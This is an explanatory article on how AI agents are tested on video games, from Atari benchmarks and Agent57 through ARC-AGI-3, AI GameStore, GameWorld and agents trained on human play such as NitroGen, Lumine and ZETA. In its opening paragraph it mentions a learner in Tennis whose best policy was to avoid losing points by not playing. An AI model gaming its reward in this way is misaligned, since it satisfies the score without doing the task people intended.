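Bellemare and colleagues adjusted the settings of their learning programs on five games, then tested the programs on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. They did not adjust the settings for the test games, but each program practised a game for 5,000 rounds before they measured its performance. On 40 of the 55 games, at least one learning program beat simple strategies such as moving at random or holding down a single button. In Tennis, the best policy was to avoid losing points by not playing.

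The same article indicates how much a simulator helps. Search programs that could save the game, try out moves and go back beat both the learners and the simple strategies on 49 of the 55 games. In Asterix, the best search program scored 290,700 and the best learner 987. Each decision took the search programs about 15 seconds and covered a twelfth of a second of play, so they were about 180 times too slow for real time.

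### The deep Q-network

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) made the Atari games famous as a test of AI. Its deep Q-network (DQN) takes four recent frames as input, shrunk and converted to greyscale. For each available action, it estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

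During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. It stores what happened over the last million frames and draws moments from this memory at random. For each one, it compares its estimate for the action it took with the reward that followed plus its highest estimate for the next moment, then changes the network slightly to reduce the difference. The random order matters because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and learning from them in sequence tends to make training unstable.

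Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. Each network got about 38 days of play, roughly 450 times as much as the professional games tester used for comparison, who had practised each game for about two hours. The networks reached at least 75% of the tester's level on 29 games. The method failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to carry out a long plan before scoring anything.

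The researchers wrote that the agent was "privy only to the inputs a human player would have". They switched off the sound for both the tester and the agent, which made the comparison fairer. But like most reinforcement learners, the agent received the score as a separate signal and, during training on some games, also the number of lives left.

### Measuring an agent against a person

Atari scores aren't comparable between games, since a good result might be 20 points in one and 200,000 in another. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

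(agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. For Breakout, for example, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) list in *Agent57* 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the human and 790.4 for their own program, also called Agent57. The program's normalised score is therefore (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 2,739%.

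| Game | Random | Human | Agent57 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 790.4 | 2,739% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 23.93 | 1,933% |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −4,202.6 | 101% |

A normalised score depends heavily on how good the human was and how much higher it is possible to score. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human scored only 2.2 points more than random play, so each point adds 45 percentage points. In Skiing, the best possible score is −3,272, or 108%, so no agent could reach 200%.

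A high average score can hide failures on individual games. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher average than Agent57, at 5,662% against 4,766%, but it beat the human on only 51 of 57 games and did no better than random play in Venture. For a test of generality, counting the games above the human level or capping each game at 100% before averaging is more informative.

### Agent57 and the cost of the last few games

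Agent57 was the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard set. Earlier programs had beaten it on about 50 and learned almost nothing on some of the rest. Most of these difficult games had one of two problems. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring any points. In Skiing, the whole reward arrives at the end, so it is hard to tell that missing an early gate spoiled the result.

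Agent57 compensates for the lack of early points with an extra reward for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. It trains 32 ways of playing, which range from exploring heavily to pursuing only the score, and a selector favours whichever has earned the most points recently.

The selector also sets how heavily the agent weights distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 1,000 decisions away (a little over a minute of play) has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so it has almost no effect. With a factor of 0.9999, its weight is about 0.90. Skiing needs the higher factor, but using it in every game makes training unstable, so the choice has to depend on the game.

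Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, which is about 2.6 years of play at 60 frames per second. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

Later work greatly reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports results for the agent MEME after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, the same as the deep Q-network had. In Alien, where the human reference score is 7,128, MEME had scored 41,049 by then, while Agent57 had reached 3,094 after a billion frames. Cutting Agent57's 78 billion frames by the factor of 200 in the title would leave 390 million, or 75 days of play. That is still about 900 times the two hours of practice that Mnih and colleagues gave their human tester.

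### Why 57 out of 57 wasn't a pass

The Agent57 method trained a separate network for each of 57 games, so the Skiing network started without anything the Breakout network had learned. The training method is broad, because the same learning rules worked for very different games. But learning time also counts in the proposed test, and Agent57's ranged up to decades of play.

The games were also public, and researchers had studied them for years. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues knew which games earlier programs had failed at, and they measured their improvements on ten of the hardest. This is a good way to do research, but it means that none of the 57 games was unseen.

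A high Atari score doesn't guarantee that the agent reacts to what it sees. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that the original software had no randomness, so the same button presses always led to the same result and an agent could do well by memorising a long sequence of them. They recommend "sticky actions", in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so that a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. The published settings for Agent57 turn sticky actions off and use a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start of each game, which makes simple memorisation harder but is a weaker check than sticky actions.

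The Atari set-up is much better suited to comparing learning methods. Everyone can use the same games and scoring, and the emulator is fast enough for researchers to repeat each experiment many times. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran Agent57 six times on every game. They could also test a single component by removing it and training again. Without separate networks for the score and for curiosity, performance on the ten hard games fell by more than 20%. Comparisons between articles are less reliable. Machado and colleagues found that researchers differed on basic matters, such as whether losing one life ends a training round and whether to tune the settings separately for each game.

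Atari results also provide little evidence about how agents would perform in modern games, which can involve 3D navigation, reading and dozens of hours of play. They also don't show whether an agent can apply what it learned in one game to another. Machado and colleagues began to address this by adding support for the alternative modes and difficulty levels that many cartridges contain, so that researchers could test an agent on a changed version of a game it knew. They considered it ideal but impractical to test agents on entirely new problems, although the GVGAI competition had been doing so on a small scale since 2014.

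## Comparisons of people and current models on unfamiliar games

By November 2026 the strongest AI models could work out small, unfamiliar games and win them. For ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best model in March had scored 0.50%.

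Two other comparisons, AI GameStore and GameWorld, use games much closer to the ones people play for fun. Models did far worse than people on both, but the published results are for models that AI companies have since replaced.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its in-house studio made 135 games and published 25 of them. The leaderboard scores come from 55 of the unpublished games.

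Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo action, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and other characters with goals. The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the model has to work out what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

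The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 30, it gets 11%. The testers stop an agent that reaches five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last level is worth a third of the total and the first is worth a fifteenth. An agent that solved every level but took many more actions than people would get a low score, so the results below 1% in March didn't mean that models had solved fewer than 1% of the levels.

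The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that matches the baseline therefore does as well as a typical person who completed the level, which is harder than matching the average tester.

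| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The scores of Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, which are smaller, cheaper models, show that not every recent model has this skill. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first set of puzzles, in which nothing moves and each task comes with solved examples. Being good at those puzzles evidently isn't enough for games whose rules the player has to discover.

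ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its more successful set-up, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

Comparing the number of actions probably favours the model somewhat. Astra had unlimited time to think before each move, while the human testers had about 20 minutes per game. The foundation paid them $5 for each game they solved, but its published protocol mentions no payment for using fewer moves, so they had good reason to press a few keys and see what happened. Even so, Astra had to learn the rules from very little experience, and blind trial and error would have taken far more actions.

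It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were. The 55 test games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones, but the format was public before the July models came out. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Anthropic could have trained Claude Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with the older Claude Fable 5, which it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3.

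The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from the series, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them. A new game can therefore come in a format the model already knows well. A score on such a game is still much better evidence of learning than a score on a famous game, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do in a game with unfamiliar controls and graphics.

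### How much the harness changes the score

In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish what the game or the surrounding software (the harness) supplies from what is left to the AI in each system they survey. On ARC-AGI-3, a small difference in the harness has a very large effect.

ARC Prize uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra played the same private games with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

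| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. The adapter also lowered the cost, from about $26,100 for the 62.7% run to about $18,800 for the 99.9% run. That is still roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

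The dispute over these settings began with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair.

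The adapter seems closer to a human player's situation. A person remembers what they were thinking one move ago without having to write it down. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game that it hadn't already worked out. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under one set of rules, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But a low score there could come from poor note-taking or from a failure to understand the game.

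Other harnesses give the model advantages over people. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and built a maze solver and a model of how the guards moved. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the older Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search its record of earlier moves. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another game. Neither game was among the three that the builders had worked with, and the harness still helped greatly on one of them. The foundation therefore reads these two results too strongly when it concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen.

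Mixing up harnesses also makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for less than two months. ARC Prize's list of results gives one score per model without naming the harness, and the 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run.

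### How AI GameStore rebuilt popular games

AI GameStore is the first sample from the "Multiverse" of human games. To build it, Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to pick those that would work as short tests. These games had to be playable within a few minutes, simple enough to rebuild in a web browser and possible to score. They also had to require no specialist knowledge, which ruled out games like poker.

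This left 100 games. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new program from a description of the original, and automated tests looked for bugs. One of the researchers then played the game and typed complaints, which the model used to correct the program. This took 4.7 rounds on average, and making each game took about half an hour. Because the levels and layouts were new, knowing the original didn't reveal the solutions. Twenty-five people compared ten of the remakes with video clips and rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100 for the source game and 16.8 for an unrelated one.

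The researchers recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten randomly chosen games for 120 seconds per game, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The harness paused the game once per second of play, and the models could keep written notes.

The best model scored 8.5, on a scale where the median person scores 100. On 30–40% of the games the models made almost no progress, scoring less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%, and on a handful of easy games they beat the median person. The differences between the top six models weren't statistically significant.

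### What the 8.5 owes to the floor

A model can score 8.5 overall without scoring close to 8.5 in any single game. Ying and colleagues divide the model's points in each game by the median person's points and multiply by 100. They raise any result below 1 to 1 and lower any result above 10,000 to 10,000. They then take the geometric mean, which for 100 games is the hundredth root of the product of the 100 results.

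Suppose a model scores 27 on 65% of the games and fails the other 35%, which count as 1 each:

27^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.5

The ordinary average of the same results is about 18. A geometric mean keeps one game with an enormous score from dominating the result, which could easily happen when games score so differently. But it needs a minimum score for each game, because a single zero would make the whole mean zero. The researchers set the minimum at 1, and a different choice would have changed the headline figure considerably.

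| Value given to a failed game | Overall score in the example |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 19.1 |

The model plays identically in all four rows. The floor also affects how much each improvement counts. In this example, raising the score on the failed games from 1 to 3.6 would improve the overall score as much as doubling the score on the other 65% of games from 27 to 54. A test of generality may be right to reward this, since it pushes developers to fix complete failures. But it makes "8.5% of the human median" a poor description of how the model plays a typical game. The share of failed games and the usual score on the rest are more informative.

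The formula also doesn't subtract a random player's score, as the human-normalised score for Atari games does. So in a game that awards points just for staying alive, a model might receive some credit for doing nothing useful.

None of this removes the gap. Even the ordinary average in the example is less than a fifth of the human level, and a model that makes no progress in a third of a set of casual phone games clearly isn't playing as people do.

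### Whether slow responses explain the gap

The one-second gaps between pauses might explain the models' low scores in games that need quick reactions. To check, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination or timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models scored between 5.9 and 8.2 on these games, about the same as on the full set. They conclude that slow reactions can't be the only cause of the low scores.

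That conclusion is right, because a model that fails an untimed puzzle hasn't failed for lack of speed. But the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of slow reactions in the action games. The models may score similarly on the two groups for different reasons, because puzzles require planning and action games require timing. There is some sign of this in the results, where games that mainly require planning averaged 3.6 and games that mainly require coordination averaged 8.3. A better test would give the models the same action game several times, pausing it every second in one run, every half-second in another and every tenth of a second in a third.

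A richer harness might also have helped. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 when it played through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while Opus 4.5 scored 5.9 in the normal harness. The difference could come from the model, the harness or both. It could also be chance, because with only ten games, the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.1 to 16.9.

### Memory, planning and learning the rules

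Three of the researchers rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game required each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or "world-model learning" (working out rules that the game's description doesn't mention). They came close to the median person only in games that depended heavily on a single ability.

In a puzzle about sorting coloured water, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour on top of another, which the game doesn't allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a remake of Angry Birds, the model often fired horizontally, without allowing for gravity, or shot away from the targets.

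The sample is large enough to show that models had a broad problem with these games, but not to show with much confidence which ability they lacked. The average memory rating across the 100 games was 0.20, or about 20 points in total, so at most about 20 games can have needed any memory. Only four games depended mainly on planning and three on learning the rules. A model may also fail a planning game because it misreads the picture.

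The models' ranking on the games closely matched their ranking on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that the games measure something broader than skill at casual games, although the comparison included only seven models.

The results are probably also out of date. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.4, which scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and the leading models have since almost perfected exploring an unfamiliar game, remembering what happened and planning from it. They would very likely score above 8.5 on AI GameStore now. It is much harder to guess how much better they would do in its action games, because nothing moves in ARC-AGI-3 while the model is thinking.

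### GameWorld

In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 34 existing browser games, with five tasks in each. The games include Pac-Man, Minesweeper, Flappy Bird, Wordle and a simple copy of Minecraft. The models were mostly newer than those in AI GameStore, but the games were familiar, and the instructions explained the rules and controls. The test therefore measures how well models play more than how well they learn a new game.

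The game pauses while the model chooses an action, and each task allows 100 actions. Software measures progress from the game's internal state, which avoids mistakes in reading the score from the screen. Progress is the share of the distance from start to target that the player covered in their best attempt, so a player who starts at level 1 with a target of level 5 and reaches level 3 scores 50%.

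For the human comparison, two postgraduate students in computer science played with the same limit of 100 actions. The "novice" had never seen the games or tasks, and the "expert" had studied the rules and practised the controls. The table gives average progress in per cent.

| Player | Arcade | Platform | Puzzle | Runner | Simulation | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 73.9 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
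| Novice | 55.5 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.3 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 21.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3 | 36.7 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 16.9 | 40.6 |

The best model made about two-thirds as much progress as the novice, which looks far better than 8.5%. Much of that difference probably comes from the scoring, since GPT-5.2 was tested in both. GameWorld uses an ordinary average, gives no extra credit beyond the target and doesn't divide by a human score. The models reached the full target in only about 21% of tasks, compared with 55% for the novice.

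The human figures are only rough guides because they come from one person at each level. The expert's lead over the novice might come from practice, or the expert might be better at games in general. The models' results are more stable. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two Qwen models, average progress typically varied by about one percentage point. That variation makes Gemini 3 Flash's small lead over GPT-5.2 unreliable, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the models and the novice.

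The models had unexpected trouble with some of the simplest games, such as Stack, where the player only has to drop a moving block at the right moment. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to poor timing. The harness may be partly responsible, because each action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and the right moment can pass before the model can act again.

Changes to the harness made much less difference here than in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 38.3% progress when it had to specify keys and mouse clicks, and 39.3% when it could choose named actions such as "jump". Giving a large Qwen model its two previous turns raised its progress from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions, and lowered it from 30.3% to 28.7% with keys and clicks. The history probably made little difference because the model had already been given the rules and had less to remember, though two turns is also very little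 history.

### Time to think and time to learn

People and models in AI GameStore played the same games for the same 120 seconds of game time. Each person saw a game only once, so any advantage people had didn't come from practising those particular games. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in the Atari experiments, where agents had hundreds of times as much practice as the human tester.

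People and models were not matched on thinking time. The game clock stopped while the models were thinking, so they took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish a game. The models did worse despite this advantage, which makes the gap more striking.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested two Qwen models with the games running while the models thought. The larger one took 6.2 seconds per step with keys and clicks and made 33.2% progress, slightly more than its 31.4% in the paused version. At the usual speed, 100 actions cover at most about 50 seconds of play in the paused version, but more than ten minutes when the game keeps running. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two results, and the higher score doesn't show that the model could keep up. Limiting both versions to the same amount of game time would give a clearer answer.

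None of the three tests measures what a player can learn over several hours. A person's attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game typically lasted seven or eight minutes, and nobody in the AI GameStore experiment came back for a second session. An agent that learns slowly but eventually masters a game would get the same low score after two minutes as one that never improves. Ying and colleagues also removed any game that people couldn't reasonably play within a few minutes. Stories, simulations and real-time strategy games are under-represented among the remaining games, and these are the genres in which players most often have to use something they learned hours earlier.

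## Agents trained on recordings of people playing

Short tests leave out the long 3D games that many people play, and developers have trained agents for these games on recordings of human play. *Lumine 2* (Tan, Zou and colleagues, December 2026) presented an agent that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours. It played in real time and used only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. But the agent had trained on Cyberpunk 2077, so this wasn't a test on an unseen game.

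### New levels, new games and new genres

A new level keeps the rules, controls and graphics of a game the agent knows, and changes only the layout or the story. A new game in a known genre has its own rules and look but shares many conventions with the training games. For example, someone who has played one third-person action game will expect the left stick to move the character in the next one. A game in a new genre lacks most of these familiar conventions, as a city-building game would for a person who has only played shooters.

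The boundary between a new level and a new game is blurry. An expansion, which adds a new story and often a new area to an existing game, is closer to a very large new level than to a new game. A sequel is somewhere between the two. Even new levels can be hard, as they were for the neural networks in the General Video Game AI competition, but the proposed test of general intelligence requires new games, preferably including some in new genres.

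Developers may also fine-tune the agent, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. If that data comes from the test game, the game is no longer unseen, even if the original training left it out.

### How NitroGen gets button presses from videos

Behaviour cloning needs frames paired with the buttons the player was holding, and ordinary gameplay videos contain only the frames. Developers can pay people to play with recording software running, but this is expensive and has limited most projects to a few games.

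For NitroGen, Magne and colleagues used videos in which the player's gamepad appears in a corner of the picture, with the pressed buttons lit up. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, started this practice, and other players took it up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and processed them in four steps:

1. Software takes 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of common controllers. If at least 20 distinctive points line up, it cuts out that part of the picture.
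2. A neural network looks at two consecutive frames, decides which buttons are down and places each stick on an 11-by-11 grid. The researchers trained it on 8 million artificial frames, made by drawing gamepads with random button states over game footage, so they knew the right answers.
3. The software discards stretches in which the player was mostly idle, because a model trained on all the video predicted "no input" too often. About 55% of the material remained.
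4. The software covers the gamepad in the remaining video. Otherwise the model could learn to read the buttons off the picture instead of looking at the game.

Magne and colleagues tested the method on recordings of six games for which they had the true inputs. It read the buttons correctly 96% of the time, and its stick readings had an R² score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Other errors are harder to remove. The gamepad picture lags slightly behind the game, and some players reassign the buttons, so the same press can have different effects in two videos of the same game.

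The final collection has 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, but the hours are spread very unevenly. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of the hours and platform games for 18.4%. Strategy and simulation games are rare because people usually play them with a keyboard and mouse.

### From one frame to sixteen actions

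NitroGen receives a single frame, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and outputs the next 16 actions, each of which sets every button and stick on the gamepad.

The model produces these actions by a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes the actions *a* that the player really made and mixes them with random numbers *ε*:

x = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions. The model receives the mixture x, t and the frame, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the real actions. For example, if the player held the stick fully to the right (1.0) and the random number was −0.6, then with t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is 1.6.

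When it plays, the model starts from random numbers and turns them into a usable action in 16 steps, each time adding a sixteenth of the change it predicts. For example, if a stick value starts at −0.6 and the model predicts 1.6 every time, each step adds 0.1 and the value ends at 1.0. The random start is useful because people do different things in the same situation. If half of the players dodge left and half dodge right, the model can dodge either way, while a model that predicts the average will stand still and get hit.

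Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving NitroGen more frames, probably because the visible scene is usually enough to choose a sensible action in a fight or a jumping section. A player needs more than the visible scene in a game that requires remembering which doors were locked or what a character said an hour ago. They describe NitroGen as a fast-reacting model that can't make long plans or follow written instructions, and intend it as a starting point for further training.

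### What the NitroGen tests measured

NitroGen's main evaluation has 30 tasks from 10 commercial games: 11 fights, 10 navigation tasks and 9 tasks based on game-specific mechanics. Attempts usually last a few minutes. NitroGen tried each task five times, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

All of this was paused play on a controlled game clock, and the researchers left real-time play for later work. To check that pausing didn't change how the games behaved, they recorded people playing and replayed the same inputs with and without random pauses. With or without pauses, the replays drifted from the original after about one minute in games with stick control and about three minutes in games with only buttons.

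NitroGen completed some of the tasks in most kinds of game without any fine-tuning. It did about equally well in games with fixed layouts, which it may have seen in its training videos, and in games that generate a new layout each time. This is decent evidence that it can handle new levels.

To test NitroGen on new games, Magne and colleagues removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on recordings of the removed game. For comparison, they trained an identical model from scratch on the same recordings. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the fine-tuned NitroGen did 52% better than the model trained from scratch in fights, 25% better in navigation and 5% better in tasks particular to that game.

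These gains are relative, so if the model trained from scratch won 40% of its fights, a 52% gain would bring the rate to about 61%. The average gain across different amounts of data was 25% for the action role-playing game and 10% for a game with randomly generated dungeons and a less common camera angle.

Experience with other games therefore helped most with skills that many games share and very little with what was specific to the new one. The test of general intelligence is mainly meant to measure how an agent handles what is specific to a new game. It also wouldn't allow 30 hours of recorded button presses from the test game, so the 52% isn't a result on an unseen game in the sense used here.

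### Lumine

*Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays in real time. It receives five screen images per second and outputs 30 keyboard and mouse actions per second, six for each image. The agent is a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so it can read the text on the screen and follow instructions.

The developers trained it on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, in three stages. It first learned to copy actions from 1,731 hours of human play. Another 200 hours, paired with written instructions, taught it to connect words with actions. The last 15 hours included examples of reasoning, which taught it to write down a thought when needed and otherwise act immediately. It keeps up to 20 recent steps in memory, or about four seconds of play, and its earlier thoughts serve as a longer memory.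 The developers had to make the system about 25 times faster before it could keep up with the game.

Lumine finished the first act (about an hour) of the game's opening story as efficiently as an expert player. It also completed the next two acts, which take a person about four hours. Those acts were in the recordings of human play but not in the reasoning examples. It then travelled to a region that was not in its training and completed a one-hour mission there, which counts as a new level.

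The developers also tried Lumine in two other games without any fine-tuning. It completed a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves, an open-world action game similar to Genshin Impact, and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. The second result is more surprising because fights in Honkai: Star Rail are turn-based, while those in Genshin Impact happen in real time. But the two games come from the same company and have similar menus and missions, so the genre was only partly new to Lumine.

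Finishing a story mission also requires less discovery than it might seem, because games like these usually tell the player what to do next and mark the place on a map. An agent that can read the instruction, walk to the marker and win ordinary fights can make a lot of progress. Doing all of this for five hours is difficult, but it takes different skills from working out an unexplained rule.

### ZETA's fast controller and slower planner

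*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A small vision-language model, the "Policy", operates the controller, while a larger general-purpose model, the "Brain", keeps track of the mission. The Policy receives the screen image, an enlarged view of the on-screen map, text that software has read off the screen, and three notes about the current goal, the plan and earlier progress. It outputs gamepad commands.

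The Policy gets a new image every 200 milliseconds. Each image determines the controls for the period from 200 to 400 milliseconds after its capture, which gives the model time to compute while the previous action is still running. If the system keeps to this schedule, a new enemy can affect the controls about 200 to 400 milliseconds after it appears, depending on how soon the next image is captured. The Goomba from the earlier example would walk 36 to 72 of its 180 pixels in that time, so Mario could still jump.

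Before each action, the Policy also checks whether the current plan still fits. If a road is blocked, the Policy can write a new plan and keep driving while the Brain updates the notes in the background. If the goal may have changed, for example because the player has recovered a stolen car and now has to deliver it, the Policy triggers a full review. The harness then releases the buttons and pauses the game. The Brain uses recent screenshots, the on-screen text and a record of the inputs carried out to revise the notes, and then play resumes.

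ZETA plays in real time between reviews but has paused play during them. People can also pause a game to think, and a fair test could allow this. But the evaluation's 20-minute limit per attempt is measured in game time, so the Brain's processing time apparently doesn't count toward it.

ZETA played on an Xbox through a digital connection, using a circuit board that converted the computer's commands into controller signals. A real controller stayed plugged in so that the console would accept the connection, but nothing moved its sticks.

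### Why copying a player can go wrong

Lu and colleagues trained the Policy on about 4,000 hours of people playing Grand Theft Auto V, an open-world crime game. In recordings like these, most actions repeat the one before. A driver might hold the accelerator for ten seconds, which is 50 identical actions in a row at ZETA's rate. A model can therefore predict most of the actions correctly by always repeating the previous one, without learning when to brake.

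To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues gave repeated actions less weight in training. The first action in a run has a weight of 1, and the kth has a weight of

0.5^(k − 1)

The weights in a run add up to less than 2 however long it lasts, so holding the accelerator for ten seconds counts for less than two separate actions. On 47 tasks from ten missions, the version trained with this rule completed 20 and the version trained without it completed 2. NitroGen's developers had a related problem with idle players and also had to change what their model learned from the recordings. Adding more hours of recordings wouldn't have fixed either problem.

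### ZETA's results in two Grand Theft Auto games

The final version of ZETA made five attempts at each of the 47 tasks. It succeeded in 66.0% of the attempts and completed 80.9% of the tasks at least once. It also made one attempt at each task in a larger set of 394, drawn from 69 missions, and completed 60.7% of them. Each task began from a prepared point in the game.

Lu and colleagues also report that ZETA completed 20 hours of the main story. A player can retry a failed mission, so an agent can advance through a story without a very high success rate. But ZETA failed all five attempts at nine of the 47 tasks, and one such task could block its progress indefinitely. In one failed attempt, it lost sight of a man it was chasing on foot. In another, it wandered around a clothes shop and never opened the menu to buy anything.

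GPT-6.2 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, attempted the same 47 tasks, controlling the game directly in one-second blocks. It completed 36.2% of them in real time and 74.5% when the game paused while it was thinking. With pauses, it apparently did better than ZETA's average attempt, so the thousands of hours of recordings seem to have helped ZETA largely by making it faster, at least on these missions.

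All of ZETA's recorded training play came from Grand Theft Auto V, so none of this tests it on an unseen game. Lu and colleagues also showed it playing Grand Theft Auto VI in live streams. They describe those results as promising but give no success rate. The sequel has much the same kind of driving, shooting and missions, so even a good score would be evidence only that ZETA can play a new game in a very familiar genre.

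### Lumine 2

Lumine 2 was trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Like the first Lumine, it receives the screen image and outputs keyboard and mouse actions in real time. It keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and another record of the last several minutes. The model and the game run on the same consumer graphics card, whereas ZETA's Policy needs eight data-centre processors.

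Besides Cyberpunk 2077, it finished the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and the opening story of Genshin Impact, starting from a new account, in 14.3 hours. A new account probably has to earn levels before it can open the later chapters, so the 14.3 hours don't mean that the agent is slower than the first Lumine, which completed content that takes people about five hours.

The most informative result is probably that Lumine 2 completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion for Cyberpunk 2077. The expansion was not in the training data, so Lumine 2 can't have relied on memorized routes through the story. But it had already learned the controls, menus and fighting system from the original game.

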